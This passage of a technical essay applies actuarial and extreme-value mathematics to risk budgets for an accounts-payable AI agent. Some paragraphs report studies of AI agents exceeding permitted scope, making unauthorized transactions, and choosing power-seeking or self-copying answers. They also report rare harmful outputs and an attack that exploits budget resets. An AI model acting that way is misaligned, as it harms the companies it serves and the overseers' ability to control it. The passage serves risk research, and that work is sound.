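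The $5,000 invoice with a 1% chance of fraud had a charge of $65 ($64.66 before rounding) with γ at 1/10,000. If ten such invoices come from unrelated suppliers, their charges total $647, which is exactly the risk of paying all ten. If all ten come from one supplier and are either all genuine or all fraudulent, paying them is as risky as paying one $50,000 invoice with the same chance of fraud. That risk is $9,060, fourteen times the sum of the charges. The entropic measure is therefore not coherent, and the sum of its charges can understate the risk when losses have a shared cause.

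Even for independent losses, the total is a measure of risk and not a limit on the money lost. For 100 unrelated invoices of this kind, the charges total about $6,470. The company loses more than that whenever two or more invoices are fraudulent, which happens in 26% of runs. To limit the money lost, the budget needs a margin on top of the charges. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(γ × total loss) gives

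P(total loss ≥ B) ≤ exp(−γ × (B − sum of charges)).

To keep this chance at or below p, the owner sets B to the sum of the charges plus a margin of (1/γ) × ln(1/p). The margin doesn't depend on the number of actions in the run. At p = 1%, the budget for the 100 invoices is about $52,500. Changing γ to 1/3,000 raises the charges but lowers the margin, and the budget falls to $26,400. The exact answer is $20,000, so a well-chosen γ comes fairly close.

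None of this helps the accounts-payable agent if its losses have no upper limit, because every charge is then infinite. Limiting the losses makes the charges finite, but the limit largely determines them. With γ at 1/10,000, each action's charge is about $270 if losses are limited to $100,000 and about $52,000 if they are limited to $200,000. Doubling the limit multiplies the charge by nearly 200, although only one action in a million loses more than $100,000. An owner who knows the limit only to within a factor of two can't say what the charge should be.

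Chen uses the entropic measure as the standard one, but neither budget guarantee relies on its additivity. The limit on true charges in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* holds for any risk measure that meets the paper's general conditions, although the paper's proof that the charges are finite covers only bounded losses. The limit on money lost in *Insuring Every Action* does not use the exponential formula.

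### What happens when heavy-tailed values at risk are added

With a heavy tail, the error from adding values at risk follows a simple formula. Suppose a run has n independent actions, and for large x each has

P(loss > x) = c × x^(−a),

where a is the tail index and c sets how common losses are. When the total is very large, a single loss almost always accounts for most of it. In a run of the accounts-payable agent, the chance that some action loses more than $100,000 is one in 10,000. The chance that two actions each lose more than $50,000 is about one in 25 million. So for large x,

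P(total > x) ≈ n × P(one action's loss > x) = n × c × x^(−a).

Chen, Cheung and colleagues (2026) study a more general version in *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails*. They replace n with a constant that depends on how the losses are related.

The value at risk at a small probability p is the x at which the chance of a larger loss equals p. For one action, this is (c/p)^(1/a). For the whole run, it is (nc/p)^(1/a), which is n^(1/a) times as large. The sum of the n separate charges is n times as large. Dividing one by the other gives

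sum of charges / run's value at risk = n^(1 − 1/a).

For a run of 100 actions, this gives:

| Tail index | Run's value at risk, as a multiple of one action's | Sum of charges, as a multiple of the run's value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 316 | 0.32 |

Adding the charges sets aside too much when the index is above 1. For the accounts-payable agent, the charges at the one-in-10,000 level total $464,000, while the value at risk for the whole run at that level is about $100,000.

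When the tail index is below 1, adding the charges sets aside too little. If the agent's tail index were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, each charge would be $17,800 and the total would be $1.78 million, about a third of the run's $5.6 million value at risk.

The error looks smaller when measured as a probability. With an index of 0.8, about one run in 4,000 would exceed the $1.78 million budget, instead of the intended one in 10,000, but the average excess in those runs would be infinite.

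Tail indexes below 1 are realistic for some of the losses an agent could cause. Chen and Wang list published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, about 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in companies, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. At an index of 1 or below, the average loss, expected shortfall and the entropic measure are infinite. Catastrophe probabilities and values at risk are finite, but the sum of the separate actions' values at risk is less than the value at risk of their combined loss.

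The formula describes only very large losses, but when the index is 1 or below, the problem affects smaller losses too. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that when independent losses follow the standard power-law distribution with an infinite average, their total exceeds the sum of their values at risk more often than intended, at every level. The paper extends the comparison to losses that occur only when a rare event triggers them, as in the accounts-payable example. Spreading exposure over more actions makes each loss smaller but losses more frequent, and with tails this heavy the frequency matters more. Insurers that pool such losses face the same problem.

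Chen, Cheung and colleagues consider a broad family of models in which large losses tend to occur together. In these models, the tail index determines whether the sum of the charges is too high or too low, and dependence between losses affects only the size of the error. With an index above 1, stronger dependence raises the run's value at risk. If losses moved in lockstep, the accounts-payable agent's value at risk would reach $464,000, which is exactly the sum of its charges. With an index below 1, stronger dependence lowers the run's value at risk, but never below the sum of the charges.

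They also show that when actions have different tail indexes, those with the lowest index determine the result at extreme levels. If a run combines many small refunds with a few payments with a much heavier tail, the payments determine how large the losses are in the worst runs.

### Why alpha-spending reserves so much

Alpha-spending, which divides the permitted chance of error equally among the actions, overcharges by much more. When the owner of the accounts-payable agent accepted a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, alpha-spending required a budget of $464,000 for the run, although the run's actual value at risk at 1% was just under $5,000.

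At 200 runs a day, a 1% chance of going over budget means about two such runs a day. An owner might prefer a chance of one in 10,000, which means about one such run every 50 days. Each action then gets an error probability of one in a million and a charge of $100,000. The charges for the run add up to $10 million, although a budget of $100,000 would be enough to meet the one-in-10,000 target. If the owner set the budget at $100,000 and kept the charges, the program would stop the agent after one action.

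The union bound puts the chance that any of the 100 actions loses more than $100,000 at one in 10,000, which is almost exact for independent losses. Alpha-spending sets aside too much because it then adds up 100 charges of $100,000, as if every action could have its worst loss in the same run. If the losses are independent and heavy-tailed, one charge is enough for the whole run, because the run's value at risk at one in 10,000 is about the same as one action's at one in a million. Alpha-spending therefore sets aside about n times as much as n actions need, whatever the tail index.

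Chen accepts that an agent may run out of budget earlier than its losses would justify, in return for a guarantee that holds throughout the run. The program records the difference between charges and losses to help set later charges. Chen also lets the owner divide the error probability unevenly, for example by giving more of it to early actions, but this raises the total charge when the actions are identical and have a power-law tail. If the first ten actions of the accounts-payable agent's run shared half of the error probability, the budget would rise from $10 million to $13.7 million.

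Independence makes $100,000 sufficient, but it is a strong assumption. Alpha-spending does not need it, but neither do other methods that cost less in this example. The table shows what each method requires to keep the chance of exceeding the budget to one in 10,000.

| Basis of the budget | Charge per action | Budget for 100 actions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk of the whole run | None | $100,000 | Independent losses |
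| Expected shortfall | $13,900 | $1.39 million | Actions known in advance |
| Average loss divided by 1/10,000 | $30,000 | $3 million | Correct average for each action, given the history |
| Alpha-spending | $100,000 | $10 million | Correct value at risk for each action, given the history |

The third row, the average-loss method, uses Markov's inequality to set the charge. Like alpha-spending, it allows for related losses and for an agent that chooses its actions as it goes, but it needs less than a third of the budget that alpha-spending does. The order reverses at stricter levels. For a chance of one in a million, the average-loss method needs $300 million and alpha-spending needs $215 million.

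If the owner is confident that the losses are independent, the ledger can be used to track only probability, with the money reserved separately. The company reserves $100,000 once for the run, charges each action its probability of losing more than that, and stops the run when the charges add up to one in 10,000. The accounts-payable agent could then complete all 100 actions with a hundredth of the money that alpha-spending would reserve.

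## From a budget to a probability of exceeding it

Ruin theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with how much money insurers must hold so that claims almost never exhaust it. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded it in 1903, and Harald Cramér brought Lundberg's work to wider notice in the 1930s. The theory relates a sum of money to the chance that losses exceed it over a stated period, and an owner needs that relation to choose a budget.

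### The insurer's reserve

The standard model carries both men's names. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, write it in this form:

reserve at time t = u + c × t − total losses up to time t

The insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Losses arrive at random, on average λ per unit of time, and their sizes are independent with mean μ. Ruin occurs when the reserve first drops below zero, and the ruin probability, ψ(u), is the chance that this ever happens.

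Income must exceed average losses, so c must be larger than λμ. Otherwise ruin is eventually certain, whatever the starting reserve. Actuaries express the excess as a safety loading θ, with c = (1 + θ)λμ. A loading of 50% means the insurer collects $1.50 for every dollar it expects to pay out. If the tail index is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite and no premium is high enough.

### What corresponds to what in an agent

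| Insurer | Agent | Where the comparison strains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Budget, in dollars | The ledger subtracts charges, while a reserve falls by actual losses |
| Premiums | Replenishment of the budget | A run earns nothing, and a refill brings in no money |
| Claims | Losses from harmful actions | The agent chooses its actions, and their losses may be related |
| Ruin | A breach: actual losses exceed the budget | The company carries on and has to bear the excess |

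The row on income matters most. Mohammadi lets whoever sets the budget choose how often to refill it, with short periods to limit sudden bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns. But refilling the budget only permits more risk; it doesn't provide cash to pay claims, as a premium does. For the full model to apply, the company has to put money into an account at a steady rate.

Over months or years, the model describes a company account that receives regular deposits and is used to pay for the agents' mistakes. For a single run, the income term disappears and only the total loss matters.

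### Lundberg's bound for light-tailed losses

Lundberg's inequality limits the ruin probability:

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−R × u)

R is the *adjustment coefficient*, the positive solution of

λ × (E[exp(R × X)] − 1) = c × R,

where X is the size of one loss. With this choice of R, the average of exp(−R × reserve) stays the same over time, because the effect of income exactly offsets the effect of losses. The quantity starts at exp(−R × u), and ruin pushes it above 1. A positive quantity whose average never changes can reach 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value, which gives the bound.

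The condition is that E[exp(R × X)] must be finite for some positive R that solves the equation. Exponentially distributed losses meet it. With a mean loss of 1 and a 50% loading, R is 1/3, so the bound gives a reserve of 13.8 for a 1% chance of ruin. For exponential losses there is also an exact formula, which Yuyu Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, derives:

ψ(u) = 1/(1 + θ) × exp(−θu / ((1 + θ)μ))

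Here that is 2/3 × exp(−u/3), which equals 1% at a reserve of 12.6. The bound therefore overstates the reserve needed by about 10%. The frequency of losses does not appear in the formula because an insurer with twice as many losses and twice the income goes through the same history twice as fast.

### The heavy-tailed result

With a power-law tail, E[exp(R × X)] is infinite for every positive R, for the same reason that the entropic charge was infinite for the accounts-payable agent. No adjustment coefficient exists, so Lundberg's bound does not apply. Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*, supplied the replacement. For a large reserve and a broad class of heavy-tailed losses,

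ψ(u) ≈ (1/(θμ)) × ∫ P(X > y) dy, with the integral running from u to infinity.

The Lomax distribution is a power law shifted so that losses start at zero. With a tail index of 2 and a mean of 1, P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−2), and its integral from u to infinity is 1/(1 + u). At a 50% loading, the ruin probability with a reserve of u is about 2/(1 + u), which falls to 1% when u is 199.

| Chance of ever being ruined | Reserve, exponential losses | Reserve, Lomax losses |
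|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 19.5 | 1,999 |
| 0.01% | 26.4 | 19,999 |

Both insurers have the same average loss and the same income. Each tenfold cut in the chance of ruin requires the first insurer to add about 7 to its reserve and the second to multiply its reserve by ten.

The heavy-tailed formula is an approximation for large reserves, which is why Konstantinidis (1999), in *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, compared it with three other methods on power-law losses. In this example, it slightly underestimates the ruin probability. Solving the model numerically gives a ruin probability of 1.09% with a reserve of 199, and lowering that to 1% requires a reserve of about 216.

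The accounts-payable agents' losses have a heavier tail than the Lomax example, with a tail index of 1.5. They average $60,000 a day, so a 50% loading means depositing $90,000 a day into the account. The formula gives a starting reserve of $17.8 million for a 1% chance of ever running out. At this tail index, the ruin probability falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the reserve, so reducing it to 0.1% would take a reserve of $1.78 billion.

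Most companies plan for a limited period. *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal* (2016) extends the heavy-tailed estimate to a fixed period and proves that it is equally reliable for short and long periods if the reserve is large. For one year of the same deposits, the starting reserve is about $4.1 million.

### Why one large loss causes the ruin

Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, proves the result with an argument that also explains it. Because income exceeds average losses, the reserve normally grows. After time t it is close to u + (c − λμ)t. A single loss that ruins the insurer at that moment has to be larger than this, and such losses occur at the rate

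λ × P(X > u + (c − λμ)t).

Adding up these rates over all future times gives the formula of Embrechts and Veraverbeke. The rest of the proof shows that every other way ruin can happen, such as two big losses or a long run of bad luck, contributes a share of the probability that becomes negligible as the reserve grows. Zachary calls this the principle of "one big jump".

The principle fails for light tails because a series of moderately bad losses is more likely than one enormous loss. According to *Path decomposition of ruinous behavior for a general Lévy insurance risk process* (Griffin and Maller, 2011), when an insurer with light-tailed losses is ruined, small claims have usually built up for some time, as if its income had been too low all along. If the losses are heavy-tailed, the insurer's history looks normal until a single claim ruins it.

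In the exponential example with a reserve of 12.6, ruin takes about 28 losses on average. Beforehand, losses arrive 50% more often than usual and are about 50% larger, so anyone watching the account would have time to react. The final shortfall averages 1, the same as the average ordinary loss. In the Lomax example with a reserve of 199, the shortfall exceeds about 200 in half of all ruins, and its average is infinite.

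An alarm that goes off when a run has lost 80% of its budget would therefore rarely help with the accounts-payable agent. In about 95% of the runs that lose more than $100,000, the run's first loss of any size causes the breach.

Ruin can be heavy-tailed even when individual losses are not. Klinge and Schmeck take exponential losses and let some of them arrive in clusters, as when one hailstorm damages many cars, without changing the average total. In one example, a tenth of the losses on average come in clusters, whose sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 2. With a 50% loading, their formula gives a reserve of about 5,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, compared with 40 without clusters. An owner who caps every payment at a modest amount could still face this kind of ruin if one cause can trigger many payments.

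### A single run

A run has no income, so its losses never shrink. The chance that they exceed the budget at some point is just the chance that the total at the end exceeds it. For independent actions with heavy-tailed losses, the one-big-jump principle justifies the approximation from the last section. For the accounts-payable agent's 100 actions, it is

P(total > B) ≈ 100 × P(one loss > B) = 0.1 × (1000/B)^1.5.

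This is how a one-in-10,000 target led to a budget of $100,000. The other 99 actions lose about $300 on average, which is so small compared with $100,000 that the true probability is less than half a percent higher than the formula's approximation.

Unlike the long-run model, this formula works even when the average loss is infinite. But it fails for light-tailed losses, because a breach can be more likely to come from several medium-sized losses together than from one large loss.

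A run of 200 actions needs $159,000 for the same one-in-10,000 target. Making the target ten times stricter multiplies B by 4.6.

### From one run to a year

If the chance of a breach is one in 10,000 on each run, the company should expect 7.3 breaches a year from its 73,000 runs. The chance of a year without any is about one in 1,500.

Insurance regulators usually set targets for a period. *M8 Ruin Models*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a rule that an insurer must stay solvent over a period with 99% probability. An owner who wants the same assurance against any breach in a year has to divide the 1% among all the runs:

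0.01 / 73,000 = about 1.4 in 10 million per run.

Solving 0.1 × (1000/B)^1.5 for this probability gives B = $8.1 million, 81 times the budget for the one-in-10,000 target. If the figure for each run is right, the union bound guarantees that the yearly chance stays within 1%, even if several runs fail on the same day.

How much the stricter target raises the budget depends on the tail. If the agent's tail index were 3, with the same smallest loss and the same frequency, the one-in-10,000 budget would be $10,000 and the yearly target would raise it to $90,000.

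If runs are independent, the company can cover all 73,000 with a single reserve instead of setting aside $8.1 million for each, because two losses of that size in one year are very unlikely. The reserve must also cover ordinary losses, which average $21.9 million a year. For a 1% chance that the year's total exceeds the reserve, the company needs about $30 million, which is the average total plus $8.1 million for one exceptional loss.

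| What the owner wants to keep unlikely | Chance | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A given run loses more than the amount | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Any run in a year loses more than the amount | 1 in 100 | $8.1 million |
| All the year's runs together lose more than the amount | 1 in 100 | $30 million |

Any of these can be a reasonable target. A per-run figure suits a decision about when to stop an agent and call a person. If the company could not survive a loss of a few million dollars, it needs one of the yearly figures. "A 99.99% safe budget" means little to it unless it knows how many runs the budget covers.

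### What resetting the budget hides

Most designs give each run a fresh budget, so earlier runs' losses don't affect the next decision. Of the $21.9 million that the accounts-payable agents lose in an average year, about $2.2 million comes from runs that lose more than $100,000. The other $19.7 million, about nine-tenths of the total, comes from runs that stay within their budgets. A report that counted only breaches would show seven incidents and omit the losses from all other runs.

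A steady fault is even harder to detect. If a new error cost the company $2,000 in every run, no run would come near $100,000, but the error would cost $146 million a year. An attacker who knows the reset schedule can deliberately spread losses across runs in the same way. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, 72% of a campaign paced to exploit the resets got through.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* lists rolling time windows among the features a contract needs. For the accounts-payable agents, the company could keep a second ledger of actual losses over the past 30 days, which average $1.8 million. Ordinary losses would have about a 1% chance of exceeding a limit of $3.3 million in a given 30-day period. The $2,000 fault adds $400,000 a day, so starting from the average, losses would reach the limit in about four days.

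That assumes the company finds out about losses promptly. It may discover a duplicate payment only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the quarter, and until then the 30-day ledger will look normal. The ledger of charges doesn't have this delay, but it wouldn't show the fault either if the charges were set before the fault appeared.

A longer window also has a drawback, because after one large accidental loss the agents would stay over the limit for up to 30 days unless a person intervened. The company would have to decide whether the loss was bad luck, in which case the remaining runs are no more dangerous than before, or evidence that the loss rate has changed.

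### When the model changes

All these figures are based on a fixed chance of loss, which is a serious weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that actuarial models depend on losses that stay stable or change gradually, while the risk of AI agents keeps changing as capabilities, uses and safeguards change. It notes that the length of the tasks a coding agent can finish on its own is doubling roughly every four months, and concludes that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone.

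A model's behavior can change greatly between releases. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found the newer model significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions. A company that had set its charges from the older model's record would have been badly wrong about the newer one, and the next release could be worse instead of better. The test also did not measure how much harm each failure would have caused.

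For the accounts-payable agents, that second quantity matters more. Suppose the company has set a budget of $8.1 million per run so that the yearly chance of a breach is 1%. If a new model makes mistakes twice as often, the yearly chance doubles to 2%. If it makes mistakes equally often but the tail index falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the yearly chance rises to 14%, and the company would need a budget of about $77 million to bring it back to 1%.

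Ruin theory can account for changing conditions. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) studies an insurer whose environment switches between several states, each with its own pattern of losses. One condition of its heavy-tailed result is met if losses are heavy-tailed in just one of those states. For an agent, each model release could be a state, and a single release prone to very large errors could dominate the long-run risk even if every other release was safe. However, applying the theory requires knowing how losses behave in each state, and a company can't know this for an unreleased model.

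Insurers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats every software release as an abrupt change in the risk and adds a separate effect for each version to the pricing model. The estimate for one group then combines the group's own record with the average for all groups. In a simplified version that Jang works out for cities, the weight on a city's own record is

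Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is the expected number of crashes in the record, and τ measures how much the logarithm of the crash rate varies between cities. Even with 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, the weights for whole cities were only 0.12 to 0.46.

A company can use the same formula to work out which parts of an old estimate it can replace quickly after a new model release. If τ = 0.5, loss rates typically differ between releases by a factor of about 1.6. The accounts-payable agents have 20 losses a day, so with this τ, the new model's own record gets 83% of the weight in estimating how often it loses money after just one day. Losses above $100,000 occur only once every 50 days. If the company changes models every four months, it will see two or three of these losses per release, and the weight on the new model's own record will reach only 38% before the next model replaces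 it.

The company can therefore find out within days whether a new model makes more mistakes, but it has to rely mostly on evidence from earlier models for the largest losses. Until it has more evidence about the new model, it can lower the number of runs. The chance of a breach is proportional to the number of runs, so starting with 20 runs a day instead of 200 cuts that chance by 90%, whatever the new model's loss rate is.

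## Estimating how large the worst losses can be

Every budget so far for the accounts-payable agent depends on an assumed tail index of 1.5. A real company would have to estimate the index from its own losses, and it would have few or no losses of the size that matters most. Hardy and Saunders (2022), in *Extreme Value Theory*, explain that the usual statistical methods work poorly here because they fit one curve to all the losses. The many ordinary losses largely determine the curve's shape, so it can fit well overall and still be badly wrong about the largest losses. Extreme value theory instead uses only the large losses in the record and extends their pattern to larger ones.

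### The peaks-over-threshold method

The company first chooses a threshold, u, and sets aside every loss below it. It subtracts u from each remaining loss to get the *excess*. It then fits a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the excesses and uses the curve to calculate the chance of losses larger than any in its records. The curve gives the chance that a loss already above u exceeds it by more than y:

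P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, is in dollars and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ (xi), sets how quickly larger excesses become rarer. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the choice of curve by showing that, for most common loss distributions, the excesses follow it more closely as the threshold rises.

If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index a = 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. A rule in lecture slides by Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) implies that the variance is infinite when ξ is 1/2 or more, and that the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. The accounts-payable agent has a ξ of 2/3, so its losses have a finite mean but infinite variance.

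Suppose N of the company's n actions lost more than u. For a small probability p, the value at risk of one action is

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × ((N/(np))^ξ − 1),

and if ξ is below 1, its expected shortfall is

ES = (VaR + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

Both formulas follow from the fitted curve, as Dodson shows in *Extreme Value Theory*, a set of lecture slides.

In a year, the accounts-payable agents take 7.3 million actions, and about 231 of them lose more than $10,000. With a threshold of $10,000, a perfect fit would give a ξ of 2/3 and a σ of $6,667. For a probability of one in a million, N/(np) is 31.6, and the value at risk is

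10,000 + 10,000 × (31.6^(2/3) − 1) = $100,000.

The expected shortfall is $300,000. The value at risk is also the run's one-in-10,000 budget, as in the last section.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that may follow a different pattern from the largest ones. If it is too high, too few excesses remain to fit a curve. *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) calls choosing the threshold arguably the hardest part of fitting the model. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), which applies the method to operational losses, adds that the standard techniques for estimating parameters do not work for the threshold.

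To choose a threshold, analysts often graph the average excess over each possible threshold. The graph is a straight line where the generalized Pareto curve fits, so they look for where it straightens. *Extreme value approach to VaR* uses this method on falls in Meta's share price, then re-estimates ξ at other thresholds to check that the estimate is stable.

For the accounts-payable agent, the average excess is always twice the threshold, so the graph is a straight line from $1,000 upward. Real losses are unlikely to follow such a regular pattern. If most small losses were duplicate payments and most large ones were fraud, the company would need a threshold high enough to exclude the duplicates. But raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 would cut a month's data from 600 losses to 19.

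Hardy and Saunders show how much such choices can matter, using a related method that keeps only the largest loss in each period. They apply it to 56 years of monthly losses on a Canadian stock index. They estimate ξ at 0.16 (a tail index of about 6) with one-year periods and 0.39 (an index of about 2.6) with two-year periods. The standard errors, 0.10 and 0.21, are so large that neither estimate rules out an exponential tail.

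### What an error in the tail index does to the budget

This table keeps the chance of a loss above $1,000 at one in 1,000 per action and changes only the tail index.

| Tail index | ξ | Budget that one run in 10,000 exceeds | Budget with a 1% chance that any run in a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $32,000 | $850,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | $100,000 | $8.1 million |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | $316,000 | $77 million |
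| 1 | 1.00 | $1 million | $730 million |

Between an index of 2 and an index of 1, the first budget grows about 32 times and the second more than 800 times.

A company could easily make an error of this size. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses a standard large-sample result for the standard error of ξ:

standard error = (1 + ξ) / √N

From one month's 19 losses above $10,000, the 95% interval for ξ is about −0.1 to 1.4, so the company could not rule out either a maximum loss or an infinite mean. A year's 231 losses narrow the interval to 0.45 to 0.88, which corresponds to a tail index between 1.1 and 2.2.

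The effect on the budget depends on how far the company extrapolates. With a year of data, the same theory gives a one-in-10,000 budget between about $70,000 and $150,000. This range is fairly narrow because the company has already seen several losses of that size. The budget for the yearly target could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $45 million.

Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ in ξ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs at least

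N = 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

losses above the threshold. Suppose a new release lowers the agent's tail index from 1.5 to 1.2, the change that raised the yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 14%. The company would need about 1,700 large losses from each model to detect it. With a threshold of $10,000, the old model would take seven and a half years to produce that many. With a threshold of $1,000, it would take three months, but only if the power law really does begin at $1,000.

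### How often a model misbehaves

The chance of a large loss is the product of two quantities:

P(loss > x) = P(the agent makes a costly mistake) × P(loss > x, given a costly mistake)

For the accounts-payable agent, the probability of a failure is one in 1,000, and the probability that a failure causes a loss greater than x is (1000/x)^1.5. Research on rare failures of language models has made progress on estimating the first probability. Some of this work uses extreme value theory, so its results are easily mistaken for estimates of how large losses can be.

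In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of a few hundred queries to predict failures among tens of thousands. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if it never did so in the test. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p). If the scores have a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0 in extreme value theory), then among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

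The method was tested on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to make predictions for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

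Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. Models may act differently when they have tools instead of a list of answers. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

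In most of these experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer would take too many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the copy, and correct for the change:

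estimated probability = average of [(original model's probability of the answer / altered model's probability) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)]

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This method can estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

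Such rare failures are widespread. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
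| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Testing an agent on one version of an invoice may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave on a slightly different one.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their rephrased requests to predict the highest probability of harm among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the result does not show that the method can predict behavior on new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, relies on an AI judge to recognize harm, and has so far been tested only on single answers from small models that do not reason before answering.

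A company could use these methods to better estimate how often the agent makes a mistake. If the rate were ten times as high as the company thought, the one-in-10,000 budget would rise from $100,000 to $464,000. But testers choose the amounts on simulated invoices, so the company needs records of real losses to estimate how loss sizes are distributed.

### What losses in other fields suggest

No public record of losses from AI agents is large enough to estimate a tail index, so the nearest evidence comes from related losses. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims with a shared cause and identified more than 150 events that each affected at least two organizations.

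They report an exponent of 1.74, which is easy to misread as a tail index of 1.74. It is the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common events of about a given size are. The tail index describes how common events above a given size are, and is always lower by one. The tail index is therefore 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. (One equation in the paper mistakenly uses 1.74 at this step, but the result is correct for 0.74.)

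An index of 0.74 would mean an infinite average, but it applies to the number of victims, weighted by the year of the claim, not to dollars. Insurance payments would be a poor measure of dollar losses because they leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit. If the total loss rises more slowly than the number of victims, the index for dollars is higher. For example, if ten times as many victims meant five times the loss, the dollar index would be about 1.06, just high enough for a finite average.

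A power law is plausible for these data, but Henderson and colleagues could not rule out two distributions with lighter tails. Their extrapolations are also very uncertain. They expect an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit data breach, the largest event in their data, once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

Decentralized finance uses software on a blockchain to hold and move money without a bank. Thefts from it are a closer match in one respect, because a program's mistake can immediately send money to a thief. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 601 technical exploits that lost $9.6 billion in total, and reported a power-law exponent of about 1.33. They do not specify whether this is the tail index or the density exponent. If it is the density exponent, the tail index is only 0.33.

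Other figures in Elem and Talmon's paper make an index of 0.33 unlikely. With an index that low, the largest theft would typically account for more than half of all losses, yet the largest exploits they name are about $600 million each. An index of 1.33 does not fit well either. If all 601 losses followed that power law, the largest 50 would make up about 54% of the total, but Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 made up about 80%. An index of about 1.1 would fit better.

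The losses may not follow a power law. In the usual version of the test for a power law, a low p-value is evidence against the fit. Henderson and colleagues used that version and counted their p-value of 0.52 in favor of a power law, but Elem and Talmon treat a result of p < 0.001 as confirmation that the losses follow one.

The accounts-payable agent's one-in-10,000 budget would be about $180,000 with an index of 1.33 and $11 million with an index of 0.74. At 0.74, the budget for the yearly target would be $84 billion, which is more than any company could reserve. An owner who cannot rule out such a heavy tail therefore has to limit how much a single action can lose.

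These records also leave out features that could make an agent's losses different. Unlike a thief, who tries to take as much as possible, an agent mostly causes losses by accident. The size of an accidental payment error depends on the invoices the company receives and on how soon someone notices. A company could learn something about how large its own worst losses might be from the sizes of its past invoices and of its human staff's errors.

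### Why severity scores cannot replace dollars

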